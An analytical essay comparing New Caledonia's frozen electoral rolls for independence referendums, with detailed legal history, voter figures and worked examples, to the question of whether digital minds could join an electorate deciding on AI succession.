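# Frozen electoral rolls in independence referendums as a model for deciding whether digital minds may vote on AI succession

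## What a frozen electoral roll is and why digital minds raise the same question

An electoral roll is the official list of people who may vote in an election or referendum. Officials usually base it on a few simple conditions, such as citizenship, a minimum age and an address in the district, and update it regularly as people come of age, move or die. Hardly anyone thinks about these conditions in ordinary elections. But when a territory votes on something hard to reverse, such as independence, and migration has been changing its population, the rule for newcomers can decide the result.

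One such rule produces a sliding roll, which includes anyone who has lived in the territory for a set period before each vote. With a ten-year rule, a person who arrived in 2014 can vote from 2024, and one who arrived in 2018 can vote from 2028. A frozen roll has a fixed cut-off date in the past, by which a voter must have lived in the territory or had some other tie to it. People who arrive later do not qualify, however long they stay. Both rolls exclude someone who moved in last month, and the difference between them can take years to show.

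### New Caledonia and its three lists of voters

The fullest example of a frozen roll comes from New Caledonia, a French archipelago in the Pacific. France annexed it in 1853, and later waves of settlement made the indigenous Kanak a minority. At the 2019 census, 111,860 of the 271,400 inhabitants, or 41.2%, declared themselves Kanak (Alber 2024, *New Caledonia*). The main political divide is between pro-independence parties, whose voters are mostly Kanak, and loyalist parties, which want to remain French and whose voters are mostly not Kanak. After deadly conflict in the 1980s, the two camps made a first peace in 1988 and signed the Nouméa Accord with the French government in May 1998. Under the Accord, France handed powers to local institutions in stages and agreed to hold up to three referendums on independence. Voters rejected independence in 2018, with 56.7% voting "No", and again in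 2020, with 53.3%. In 2021 independence leaders called for a boycott, turnout fell to 44%, and the "No" share rose to 96.5%.

A New Caledonia resident can look herself up on three electoral rolls through the French government's registration site, Service-Public's *New Caledonia*. The general roll is open to every French citizen of voting age who registers in the territory. The other two are restricted, each with its own conditions. The figures below come from *Projet de loi constitutionnelle, adopté par le Sénat* (Metzdorf, 2024). Nicolas Metzdorf was the National Assembly's rapporteur on the 2024 bill to reopen one of the restricted rolls. He opposes the freeze, so his account of its history is partisan, but the voter numbers are official.

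| List | Votes it serves | Registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| General roll | French presidential, parliamentary, European and municipal elections, and national referendums | 221,597 (February 2024) |
| Referendum roll | The independence votes of 2018, 2020 and 2021 | 184,364 (December 2021) |
| Provincial roll | Elections to the three provincial assemblies and, through them, to New Caledonia's Congress | 178,374 (2023 revision) |

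Many accounts confuse the two restricted rolls. Alber's otherwise careful history at one point gives 8 November 1998 as the cut-off for both, but Maclellan (2015) pointed out that their cut-off dates differ. The difference matters because the deadly unrest of May 2024 concerned a French bill to reopen the provincial roll, but not the referendum roll.

The provincial roll is also the best example of what freezing does, because French law has at different times opened it to later arrivals and closed it to them. Under the 1998 Accord, people who were on the general roll but had not lived in the territory long enough to vote that year could vote once they had lived there for ten years. The Accord did not say clearly whether people who came after 1998 could later qualify in the same way. In 1999 France's Constitutional Council decided that they could, which made the roll a sliding one. In 2007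 the French parliament amended the constitution so that they could not, and the roll has been frozen since. The two camps still dispute which rule they agreed to in 1998.

Suppose a nurse moved from Lyon to Nouméa, the capital, in March 2000 and registered to vote straight away. On a sliding roll, she would have reached ten years' residence in March 2010 and voted in the provincial elections of 2014. On the frozen roll, she missed the cut-off date by sixteen months, so she could not vote in the provincial elections of 2014 or 2019, and still could not in June 2026, after twenty-six years in the territory. Suppose a colleague made the same move in March 1997. He was on the general roll in 1998, so he qualified after ten years, in 2007, and has voted in every provincial election since. Both have voted for the French president and their mayor all along, because those elections use the general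 roll.

Defenders and opponents of the restriction each object to a different injustice. Maclellan describes the main independence coalition, the Front de Libération Nationale Kanak et Socialiste, as seeking redress for a people outnumbered in their own country by generations of settlers. He writes that most of the other communities appeal to the universal rights of French citizens. In May 2026 the French parliament widened the provincial roll slightly to include the natifs, people born in New Caledonia whom the rules had left off it. *French Constitutional Council approves changes to New Caledonia’s electoral roll* (Decloitre, 2026) reported that the change gave more than 10,000 people a vote. The nurse from Lyon was still excluded. Provincial elections followed on 28 June, two years late. Independence parties won 26 of the 54 seats in Congress and loyalists 24, almost exactly the balance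 of 2019. Denise Fisher concluded in the Lowy Institute's *New Caledonia plus ça change* (2026) that the wider roll had made little difference.

### Digital minds and the dispute over their moral status

A digital mind is a mind running on computer hardware that has, or may have, interests that matter for its own sake. The term covers both future AI systems and detailed simulations of human brains. Philosophers call mattering in this way moral status. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) adopts a definition on which an entity has moral status if it or its interests matter morally to some degree for the entity's own sake. For example, an owner who starves a dog wrongs the dog, but one who lets a car run out of oil does not wrong the car. The definition of a digital mind includes "or may have" because anyone who writes voting rules for digital minds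 in the near future will do so while people still disagree about which machines, if any, have moral status.

Digital minds raise the same problem as settlers in New Caledonia because someone could deliberately and quickly change the number of voters. A government can encourage settlers to move to a territory before it votes, and someone who owns enough computers might one day be able to create voters. Bostrom and Shulman warn that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies will have to regulate the creation of such minds or modify "one person, one vote". In this report, "voter creation" means bringing minds into existence to gain their votes.

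Whether any machine yet has interests of this kind is still disputed, and two of the companies building the technology have taken opposite sides. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document it uses to shape their character. In it, the company calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain". It reasons that people normally judge whether another creature can feel by how closely its behaviour and body resemble their own, and Claude's mix of similarities and differences is unlike that of any human or animal. The way Claude learned to talk also makes its behaviour harder to interpret. Anthropic admits that the cost of treating its models well could tempt it towards the convenient answer. In October 2026 it barred users from abusing the models, though only in extreme cases, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel"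 behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026).

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, writes in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that "AIs are not conscious." He argues that consciousness probably evolved to keep living bodies alive and stable, and that language models have no body to maintain. He calls Anthropic's reasoning circular because the company trains Claude on a text about its possible moral status, and Claude then repeats the text's uncertainty to users. He also fears that a powerful system that believes it has rights may be impossible to control.

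The charge of circularity is a good reason to discount what Claude says about itself. It is a weaker objection to Anthropic's stated case, which rests mainly on the difficulty of judging an unfamiliar kind of mind. The worry about control is also serious, but it concerns what people should do about machine minds. A being could have interests even if recognising them were dangerous. Suleyman's argument from biology is weaker than his headline, because he grants that the science is unsettled and says only that consciousness is "very likely" biological. Bostrom and Shulman take the opposite view, that silicon processors running the right computations could be conscious. No experiment has decided between them. An answer would not settle who may vote either, since infants have moral status and no country lets them vote.

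Forecasts of when digital minds might arrive are correspondingly imprecise. The most detailed come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which surveyed 67 people in early 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. It used a narrower definition than the one above, counting only computer systems capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such systems are possible, and a 20% chance that one would be created by 2030, rising to 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad caution that they probably recruited too many people who already took the idea seriously. Still, a larger survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, summarised in *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), produced similar median estimates of 25 to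 30% for AI with subjective experience by 2034.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. The spread of answers matters more for choosing a cut-off date, because a few informed people think digital minds may already exist. The median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 4.5% chance that digital minds would exist by 2025. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports another survey, of 247 people recruited through consciousness conferences, in which 6% said that some current AI systems are conscious and 39% said that some future ones will be. The question had no "don't know" option, so we can't tell how many respondents were unsure. An official in New Caledonia could check the nurse's registration to establish when she had arrived, but there is no agreed way to establish that a digital mind has come into existence.

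### A vote that nobody has called

AI succession means that AI systems either take over from humanity as the main holders of control over the future, or replace humanity so that eventually no people are left. In the first, milder version, people live on, perhaps comfortably, but no longer decide what direction the future takes.

Some thinkers have welcomed the prospect. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and rightful heirs. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who later shared the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that the handover is inevitable and that people should plan for it without fear. Others oppose it, including Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against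 uncontrolled AI development. Hardin (2026), in the press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him attacking companies for racing towards AI "designed to replace people". Prince Harry says in the same press release that "the future of AI should serve humanity, not replace it."

No government or international body has scheduled a vote on AI succession. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of none that had even a plan for the possible emergence of digital minds. Still, the idea that the public should have to agree first has wide support, most visibly in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Future of Life Institute launched the statement in October 2025, and it now has more than 71,000 signatures. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially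 all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

That is a demand for something like consent, but the Statement doesn't mention a vote or specify who the public is or how much support would count as strong. In the press release, which is hardly more precise, Hardin complains that companies are proceeding without "broad public consent", and Aguirre says that his side, unlike the developers, has asked humanity. But the poll the institute had commissioned covered only Americans, who are about 4% of humanity. Of the respondents, 64% thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

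The Statement has no cut-off date either. Its signatories ask for buy-in from whoever makes up the public when someone proposes lifting the ban. By then, the public might include digital minds, or machines that many people believe to be digital minds. If so, the public's answer could differ from the one humans alone would have given, and whoever made those minds or machines could have chosen that answer in advance. Would fixing the electorate before digital minds can be created protect a vote on AI succession, or would it unjustly exclude minds whose future is at stake?

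## The problem the roll was meant to solve: settlement that changes the result

A government that expects to lose a vote on a territory's future can try to persuade the residents or bring in people who already agree with it. Moving people is slow and expensive, but the effect lasts because settlers stay and raise children who will also vote. Colonial powers were well placed to do this because they controlled the ports, recruited the workers and wrote the voting rules, while the people already living in a colony had little say over who arrived. A French prime minister recommended this method in writing for New Caledonia.

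### Nickel and the Messmer letter

The Kanak gained the vote late and became a minority soon afterwards. For a decade after 1946, only about a thousand Kanak teachers, clergy, chiefs and other notables could vote, and France extended the right to all adult Kanak only in 1957 (Tutugoro 2020, *Incompatible Struggles*). The Kanak share of the population fell from 51% in 1956 to 42% in 1976, according to *Rapport d'étape sur la situation en Nouvelle-Calédonie*, a report to the French National Assembly (Rimane, Gosselin and colleagues 2024).

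A nickel boom caused much of this settlement. The Vietnam War pushed up demand for nickel, which hardens the alloys used in armour and missiles. Chappell (2003), in *The Kanak Awakening of 1969-1976*, counts 15,000 French and Polynesian arrivals between 1969 and 1971, which raised the population by a fifth, and 25,000 new settlers by 1976. The French state opened a special office to recruit them.

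The newcomers helped change what the territory voted for. In 1967 the Union Calédonienne, then a party of both Kanak and Europeans, won 69% of the vote on a promise to restore powers of self-government that Paris had taken back. Early the next year the territory's assembly voted 23 to 8 for autonomy. Within a few years most voters opposed autonomy. Chappell names the new immigration as one of the causes, but the party was also losing supporters for other reasons.

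In July 1972 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer wrote to his minister for the overseas territories about how to keep New Caledonia French. Tutugoro reprints a long passage from the letter, dated 19 July, though other accounts date it a day or two earlier. Messmer thought that, short of a world war, only a nationalist claim by the indigenous people, perhaps allied with other Pacific islanders, could threaten the French presence. For the near future he recommended "massive immigration" from mainland France and overseas departments such as Réunion. In the long run, he wrote, France would avoid the nationalist claim only if communities from outside the Pacific formed "a majority demographic mass".

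He also argued that women and children had to come as well as men, or the effect would not last. He thought private companies should reserve jobs for immigrants, and that officials could arrange this without written rules. If all went well, he expected New Caledonia to be a small, prosperous French territory comparable to Luxembourg in twenty years.

The letter is strong evidence of what Messmer wanted, but weaker evidence of why the Kanak became a minority. A speaker in the Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 8 juillet 1988* (1988) accused Messmer's government of reversing the Melanesian (Kanak) majority in 1972 by bringing in Europeans. But by Chappell's figures, 15,000 of the 25,000 settlers had arrived before Messmer wrote the letter, and many of them presumably came for the wages. Fisher (2022), in *France and New Caledonia*, goes further than Chappell in saying that France brought people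 in specifically to outnumber the Kanak. The safest reading is that the boom drew migrants, the state encouraged them, and the prime minister saw that they could be useful in a future vote.

Opinion on independence closely followed ethnic lines. Kohler (1987), a French sociologist working in the territory, estimated that 80% of Melanesians and 5% of Europeans supported it. With a gap that wide, changing the proportions of the two groups could change the result without changing any voter's mind.

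### The 1987 referendum

Talks near Paris in 1983 made it seem for a while that the two camps might agree on who should vote, but the main loyalist party refused to sign the resulting declaration. Independence leaders had accepted that some non-Kanak residents, whom they called "victims of history", could take part in a future referendum. Tutugoro explains that the phrase covered people who were in New Caledonia through no fault of their own, such as the descendants of convicts and indentured workers, and migrants from other French Pacific islands.

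Four years later a new French government held the referendum on a sliding roll, which let registered voters take part once they had lived in the territory for three years. The independence coalition thought three years was far too short and called a boycott. On 13 September 1987 turnout was 59.1%, and 98.3% of the votes were for staying French.

Pierre-Louis Blanc, France's ambassador to the United Nations, sent the UN a memorandum with his government's defence of the vote (Blanc, 1987, *Letter dated 10 October 1987 from the Permanent Representative of France*). The defence is stronger than the lopsided result suggests. The three-year residence requirement was already a restriction, since French elections normally required six months, and it removed 6% of registered voters. France had used the same period in the referendum that led to Djibouti's independence, and the General Assembly had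 accepted it. The government said it wanted to include only the permanent population, "those truly affected" by the territory's future. This is a version of the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The government also argued that reserving the vote for one ethnic group would violate "one man, one vote".

It also disputed the size of the boycott. More than 30% of voters in New Caledonia usually abstained, and turnout had been lower, at about 50%, in two earlier elections that the same parties boycotted. *A Decolonisation Test for France in the Pacific* (Chappell 2022) nevertheless reports that 80% of the Kanak stayed away. The two claims are compatible. If the Kanak made up 43% of the roll, as they did of the population, a boycott by 80% of them would account for 34 percentage points of the 41% who did not vote.

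A longer residence rule probably would not have changed the winner. Kohler judged from recent elections that about 65% of the population wanted to remain French, so loyalists would very likely have won if everyone had voted. A ten-year rule would not have excluded the nickel boom settlers either, since anyone who had come by 1976 had lived there for at least eleven years. The three-year rule mattered more for later votes, because France could always bring in more people and wait three years for them to qualify.

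The French memorandum warned that restricting the vote to part of the population could lead to violence, but violence followed a vote that France had refused to restrict in that way. In April 1988 independence activists killed four gendarmes on the island of Ouvéa and took others hostage, and 19 activists and two soldiers died in the army's assault. The roll was one of several grievances, which also included new regional boundaries and powers. The peace agreements that followed provided for another referendum within ten years and, as Rimane and colleagues note, barred anyone who arrived after 6 November 1988 from voting in it. The two camps later postponed that referendum, but they had accepted the idea of a fixed cut-off date.

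### What the United Nations says about settlers

The UN had already opposed settlement of this kind in December 1980, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 35/118, the *Plan of Action for the Full Implementation of the Declaration* (1980), on ending colonial rule. The resolution calls on member states to discourage or prevent the systematic influx of outside immigrants and settlers into territories under colonial domination, on the grounds that it disrupts the make-up of the population and may seriously obstruct a people's genuine exercise of self-determination.

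That closely describes Messmer's plan, but it was of limited use to the Kanak. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations. France also denied that New Caledonia was a colony, even after December 1986, when the Assembly put the territory back on its list of places awaiting decolonisation. The passage on settlers concerns what governments should do about immigration. It leaves open whether settlers who have already arrived, and may have lived in a territory for decades, should vote.

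So both camps could appeal to the UN. France pointed out in 1987 that referendums under UN auspices had generally used residence alone to define the electorate. Independence politicians still cite the rule against mass immigration, as one did when speaking to Rimane and colleagues in 2024. The two positions conflict only if every resident must have a vote. A UN member could accept that newcomers may settle in a territory but use a frozen roll to deny them a vote on its independence.

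### How many added voters it takes

Suppose that one side leads by M votes, and that n more people then vote, a share p of them against the leading side. The trailing side gains np votes and the leading side gains n(1 − p). The lead therefore shrinks by the difference, n(2p − 1), and the result changes when

n(2p − 1) > M.

In October 2020, New Caledonia rejected independence by 9,970 votes, according to Tutugoro's count. Because "No" won, extra voters could have changed the result only if most of them supported independence. The last column allows for abstention by assuming that newcomers turn out at 85.7%, the rate in the actual vote.

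| Share of added voters opposing the winner (p) | Reduction in the lead per 100 votes | Added votes needed | Added registered voters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9,971 | 11,634 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 16,617 | 19,390 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 49,851 | 58,169 |

The number of newcomers needed to change the result rises steeply as they become less united. A unanimous bloc could have overturned the result with votes equal to about 5% of the 2021 referendum roll, while a group split 60 to 40 would have needed 27%. If the newcomers split evenly, no number is enough, and if most of them back the winning side, they add to its lead. This is why creating voters could require far fewer newcomers than settlement. Messmer could only guess how French families would vote after twenty years in the Pacific, whereas someone who designed digital minds to hold a particular opinion might get nearly all of them to vote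 the same way.

The same formula works for taking voters off a roll. If 95% of a group voted "No", as Kohler's figure for Europeans in 1987 would imply, removing 11,078 of its voters would have given independence a majority in 2020. That is fewer than half the number of settlers who had come by 1976. Settlement on that scale was easily large enough to affect the result, but this does not prove that the boom decided the 2020 referendum, because many of those settlers had left or died by then, some were Polynesians, and others had children who could vote.

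A boycott makes the calculation nearly meaningless, because M no longer measures how far apart the two sides are. In the boycotted referendum of 2021, according to Chappell, 41% of the electorate voted "No" and 2% voted "Yes". The lead had grown from 9,970 votes to roughly 70,000 in fourteen months, and migration explained almost none of the increase. By the formula, the result was about seven times harder to overturn than in 2020, but it had much less authority. A local historian had warned that a vote without the Kanak would be legal but would lack legitimacy.

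p is also hard to know in advance when people move for their own reasons. Migrants from Wallis and Futuna, two French islands to the north-east, came largely to work, and their community now makes up about 8% of the population. Its main party, Éveil Océanien, supports neither independence nor the loyalists, and in 2019 its three members of Congress helped elect an independence leader as the chamber's president. Official figures reported by Rimane and colleagues show almost 16,000 more departures than arrivals between 2017 and 2022, while independence leaders were still describing an invasion. The figures are evidence against any claim that the population is being swamped, but a net total doesn't show who left and who replaced them, which the formula depends on.

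### Settlers who were sent and migrants who just came

Suppose a mechanic moved from Marseille to Nouméa in 1970 because the pay was better. Another made the same move in 1973, after an official who agreed with Messmer spoke to the employer. Both voted loyalist for the rest of their lives. The government had a political motive for the second move and perhaps none for the first. But neither man came to vote, and their votes had the same effect.

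It would be hard for a roll to exclude only settlement intended to swing a vote, even though this would spare ordinary migrants, who have done nothing wrong. The political motive usually belongs to the government that recruits the settlers, so officials would have to exclude the second mechanic for a plan he may never have heard of. They would also seldom have proof. Messmer's letter is unusually frank, and even he advised favouring immigrants for jobs without putting the rules on paper. The long argument over Quebec's naturalisations before its 1995 referendum suggests that motives are no easier to establish elsewhere.

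The "victims of history" formula of 1983 was meant to distinguish newcomers by how they had come. Its weakness was that one side in the referendum would in effect have approved the other side's voters, because the declaration opened the vote to other ethnic groups whose legitimacy the representatives of the Kanak people recognised. A cut-off date is cruder and excludes ordinary migrants along with those sent to change the result, but officials can apply it without judging anyone's motives or asking either side for permission.

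Intent seems to matter more for deciding whether to freeze a roll at all. If nobody is trying to change the electorate, a sliding roll lets newcomers vote as equals once they have stayed long enough to show some commitment. It offers little protection against a government as patient as Messmer. He was planning for what the territory would be in twenty years, and under a ten-year rule a family that arrived in 1973 would have been voting by 1983. With a frozen roll, bringing in settlers after the cutoff would gain such a government no votes, however long they stayed.

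A frozen roll does not exclude people who arrived before the cut-off date. New Caledonia's 2018 referendum roll included migrants who had come from France in the 1970s and 1980s, and one Kanak organisation, the Congrès Populaire Coutumier Kanak, refused to take part because it believed the Kanak would always be a minority on such a roll. To keep the settlers of the nickel boom from voting on independence, France would have had to fix the date by about 1969, when no independence referendum was expected.

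## How New Caledonia's two restricted rolls decide who votes

The Nouméa Accord of 1998 provided for two restricted electorates, and a French law of 19 March 1999 set the conditions for joining each (Légifrance, 1999). It is an organic law, which ranks between the constitution and ordinary statutes. Article 218 covers the referendum roll and article 188 covers the provincial roll. Under both, a voter must already be on the general roll.

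Some people in New Caledonia could vote on independence but not for their provincial assembly, while others could vote for the assembly but not on independence. The provincial roll had 177,157 names in 2021, about 7,000 fewer than the referendum roll that year (Gosselin, 2026, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*). In 2006, a committee of the Sénat, France's upper house, had described the referendum roll as a narrower version of the provincial one and noted that nobody disputed it.

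### Eight ways onto the referendum roll

Article 218 lists eight ways to qualify to vote, (a) to (h), and a voter needs to meet only one. Several refer to the vote of 8 November 1998, in which the territory approved the Accord. Only people who had lived in New Caledonia since 6 November 1988 could take part in that vote.

| Ground | Who qualifies |
|---|---|
| Past eligibility | (a) Anyone who was on the roll for the 1998 vote |
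| | (b) Anyone who met its residence condition but had not registered |
| | (c) Anyone who failed the residence condition because of an absence for family, work or medical reasons |
| | (g) Anyone born before 1989 who lived in the territory from 1988 to 1998 |
| Birth or customary status | (d) Anyone with customary civil status, or born in New Caledonia and with the centre of their "material and moral interests" there |
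| Descent | (e) Anyone with a parent born in New Caledonia, and with the centre of their own interests there |
| | (h) Anyone born since the start of 1989 with a parent who met the conditions for the 1998 vote |
| Long residence | (f) Anyone with 20 years' continuous residence by 31 December 2014 |

Past eligibility works like an acquired right, so a woman who voted in 1998, moved to Sydney for ten years and came home in 2015 could vote on independence in 2018 if she had registered again. Route (g) similarly covers people who were too young to vote in 1998. A boy whose parents brought him from Marseille in 1987, when he was five, could qualify because he had lived in New Caledonia through the same ten years as the adults who voted.

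Most Kanak have customary civil status, a separate legal status under which custom governs matters such as marriage and inheritance. This status is enough by itself to qualify a person to vote. Other people born in New Caledonia must also show that their material and moral interests are centred there. Article 218 doesn't define that phrase, but French officials use the same one to decide which civil servants belong to an overseas territory, and they look at where a person's home, family and property are. The Accord, as the Sénat reprints it, seems to apply this test to people with customary status as well, which would make Article 218 slightly more generous to the Kanak.

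A test this vague gives officials a lot of discretion. In 2015 the French parliament created an expert commission to advise on doubtful cases, chaired by an administrative judge and with members proposed by the political groups in Congress. Parliament also reduced the number of doubtful cases by having officials presume that locally born people already on the provincial roll had their interests in the territory. Gomès's *Proposition de loi organique visant à permettre l'inscription d'office* describes a later bill to enrol locally born voters automatically, on a presumption that required only three years' continuous residence.

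The long-residence route has a fixed cutoff rather than a sliding one. The twenty years had to be complete by 31 December 2014, so nobody who arrived after 1994 could ever use it, however late the referendum took place. Chauchat (2017), a law professor in Nouméa, therefore describes the referendum electorate as frozen since 1994, except for young people coming of age.

That cut-off had already passed when the two camps signed the Accord in May 1998, so anyone who then moved to New Caledonia to vote on independence was more than three years too late. A future cut-off would have given each side a reason to bring people in before it.

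People who had arrived somewhat earlier only had to stay long enough to qualify. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Ms. Marie-Hélène Gillot v. France* (2002) concerned 21 residents whom officials had excluded from the 1998 vote. By their own account, two were born in the territory and the others had lived there for between three years and four months and just over nine years. France calculated that 20 of the 21 would complete twenty years' residence by the end of 2014 if they stayed.

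Under both articles, time away for national service, study, work, family or medical reasons does not interrupt the residence of someone who already lived in the territory. A Kanak student could spend five years at university in Toulouse without interrupting their residence. The complainants objected that this let Kanak and Caldoches, the long-established European families, keep their votes through long absences, while people like themselves who lived there all year could not vote.

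### The provincial roll and the annex table

Article 188 is shorter but caused far more trouble. It admits three groups of voters. The first is people who met the conditions for the 1998 vote. The second is people on the "annex table" who have lived in New Caledonia for ten years at the date of the election. The third is people who came of age after 31 October 1998 and meet one of three conditions. They had lived in New Caledonia for ten years by 1998, they have a parent who met the conditions for the 1998 vote, or they have a parent on the annex table and ten years' residence of their own.

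The annex table listed people who were on the general roll but could not vote in 1998, usually because they had arrived too recently. It had 8,868 names that year, or 7.9% of the general roll, according to Gosselin. The dispute over a sliding or a frozen roll was about whether officials should keep adding names to the table after 1998. If they stopped, only people already on it could gain the vote under the ten-year rule.

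The wording of the Accord fits either reading. It admits people on "the" annex table who will have ten years' residence "at the date of the election", a phrase that Chauchat singles out. This suggests a fresh count before each election, but a closed table would need the phrase too, because people who came in 1990 and 1997 would reach ten years at different elections. Later in the same sentence, the Accord mentions a parent on "an" annex table, as if there could be more than one. The negotiators had little time to clarify this because, according to the Sénat report, they agreed on the wording of the corresponding articles of the law only on the eve of the National Assembly's debate.

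France's Constitutional Council based its sliding reading on the text of the law. In *Loi organique relative à la Nouvelle-Calédonie* (1999), it started from article 189, which makes the annex table permanent and requires officials to revise it every year. The Council reasoned that a table revised every year must always contain everyone on the general roll who cannot yet vote in provincial elections. Officials add people who have just settled and remove those who qualify for the restricted roll. Anyone on the table could therefore vote in provincial elections after ten years' residence, even if they had arrived after 8 November 1998. The Council added that no other definition matched what parliament had intended when it put the Accord into the constitution.

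This is a persuasive reading of the 1999 law but a less convincing account of what the two camps had agreed. The Sénat report says that in the 1998 talks the independence coalition accepted, at the loyalists' request, that people who had arrived before 1998 could vote for the provinces after ten years. A concession about earlier arrivals fits a closed table much better than an open one. But the report accompanied the bill to freeze the roll, eight years after the talks, so its author had a reason to describe them that way.

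The 2007 constitutional amendment froze the roll by closing the annex table to new names. It specifies that the table is the one drawn up for the 1998 vote, which lists the people who could not take part (Assemblée nationale, 2007). The ten-year rule stayed in place, but after November 2008 almost nobody was left to qualify under it, because everyone on the table who had stayed in the territory had completed ten years there.

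The timing made this freeze easier. Even on the sliding reading, people who arrived after the 1998 vote could not have completed ten years' residence until November 2008, and the next provincial election was in 2009. Parliament closed the roll two years before that election. It took away a vote the newcomers expected to have, which is a real loss, but it did not have to remove thousands of existing voters from the roll.

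Closing the table also made the date of a voter's registration decisive. After the 2014 provincial elections, independence parties claimed that more than 6,000 people had voted illegally. France's highest court then held that voters must have been on the roll since 1998, unless they could prove ten years' residence before that year, as RNZ's *French court defines New Caledonia eligibility* (2015) reported. A person who arrived in 1996 but did not register until 1999 was therefore permanently excluded.

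### Four residents and their votes

The four invented people below illustrate the conditions. All are French citizens who joined the general roll as soon as they could and never left New Caledonia for long. The father of the nurse's child also arrived in 2001.

| Resident | Referendum roll | Provincial roll, if it had kept sliding | Provincial roll, as frozen in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, arrived February 1996 | Never | From the 2009 election | From the 2009 election |
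| Nurse, arrived January 2001 | Never | From the 2014 election | Never |
| Nurse's child, born in Nouméa in March 2002 | 2020 and 2021 | From the 2026 election | Only because the rules changed in 2026 |
| Kanak man, born June 2000 | 2018, 2020 and 2021 | From the 2019 election | From 2019, if a parent met the 1998 conditions |

The teacher missed the cut-off for the referendum roll by about thirteen months, so she could not vote in the first referendum, although she had lived in New Caledonia for more than 22 years by then. She has voted in every provincial election since 2009 because she was on the annex table in 1998 and completed ten years of residence in February 2006.

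A real lecturer, Bruno Py, was in nearly the same position. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Case of Py v. France* (2005), he took up a university post in Nouméa in September 1995. In 1997 the mayor told him that he could not vote in the 1998 ballot because his residence in New Caledonia did not date back to 1988. In 1999 officials refused him a vote in provincial elections because he lacked ten years' residence. He later moved to Nancy. If he had stayed, he would have qualified for the provincial roll in September 2005, but never for the referendum roll.

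By the third referendum, in December 2021, the nurse had lived in the territory for almost 21 years. A plain twenty-year rule would have let her vote. But the twenty years had to be completed by the end of 2014, so staying longer could not qualify her.

The nurse's child turned 18 in March 2020 and voted in that October's independence referendum, in which the nurse could not vote. The child qualified for the referendum roll by being born in New Caledonia and having their life centred there, regardless of who the parents were. The provincial roll also required a parent who had been eligible in 1998 or was on that year's annex table, and neither parent had arrived by then. The child therefore could not vote in the elections that decide who sits in Congress until a law that the Assemblée nationale adopted in May 2026 admitted the natifs, people born in the territory, to the provincial roll.

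The result for the young Kanak man is the most surprising, because his customary civil status put him on the referendum roll but article 188 has no such route onto the provincial roll. His provincial vote depended on how old his parents were in 1998. If his mother was 25 then and had lived in New Caledonia since 1988, he could vote in 2019. If both parents were 17, they could join the provincial roll at 18, because they had ten years' residence in 1998. But they had been too young to meet the conditions for the 1998 vote, so he could not qualify through them, even if his grandparents had voted that year.

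Delaporte, Saulignac and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement N°CL11*, tried to fix this by replacing "parents" in article 188 with "ascendants", so that a grandparent would count. The committee rejected the amendment in favour of the simpler clause on local birth. Of the 10,569 natifs in Gosselin's count, 4,145 had customary civil status, so a restriction that independence leaders had sought for the Kanak ended up excluding several thousand of them.

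### New adults on a frozen list

The cutoff date on a frozen roll limits which arrivals can vote, but the roll also needs a rule for admitting children when they reach voting age, or it will die out with its first members. New Caledonia's provincial roll grew by 31% between 2009 and 2021, from 135,250 names to 177,157, when almost nobody remained to be added from the annex table. Gosselin puts the average growth at 2% a year and attributes it to young people who meet the conditions, though registration drives before the referendums presumably brought in some older residents too. The referendum roll gained 10,199 names between the votes of 2018 and 2021, slightly more than the 9,970 votes by which "No" won in 2020.

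The two rolls have different rules for young people. A child of recent immigrants could join the referendum roll if the child was born in New Caledonia and had a life centred there. The provincial roll was closed to that child until 2026, and its descent rule extended only one generation beyond the adults of 1998. This difference explains most of the reversal since 2006, because children like the nurse's were joining the referendum roll while the freeze kept newcomers like her off the provincial roll.

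Admitting people by birth barely weakened the protection against settlement, because children take 18 years to reach voting age and may not vote as their parents want. A couple who moved to New Caledonia in 2001 to influence the vote would have waited until about 2019 for their first extra voter. Neither limit necessarily applies to digital minds. If a company could make a thousand copies of one overnight, a rule that admitted every mind created in the territory would cancel the effect of the cut-off date. Requiring a qualified parent, as the provincial roll did, might be no safer, since a single qualified mind could be the "parent" of all thousand.

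### Three referendums

After a "No" in the first or second referendum, a third of the members of Congress could ask for the next one. The numbers of voters excluded in the table below are approximate, calculated by subtracting the referendum roll from Gosselin's yearly figures for the general roll.

| | 4 November 2018 | 4 October 2020 | 12 December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum roll | 174,165 | 180,799 | 184,364 |
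| On the general roll only | 35,173 (17%) | 33,906 (16%) | 35,909 (16%) |
| Turnout | about 81% | 85.69% | 43.87% |
| "No" to independence | 56.67% | 53.26% | 96.5% |

The referendum roll excluded about one registered voter in six, but this almost certainly did not change the winner. Most of those excluded had moved to New Caledonia after 1994, many from mainland France, and they would probably have voted heavily to stay French. If they had turned out in 2020 at the same rate as everyone else and nine in ten had voted "No", the "No" share would have risen from 53% to about 59%, and the lead from just under 10,000 votes to about 33,000.

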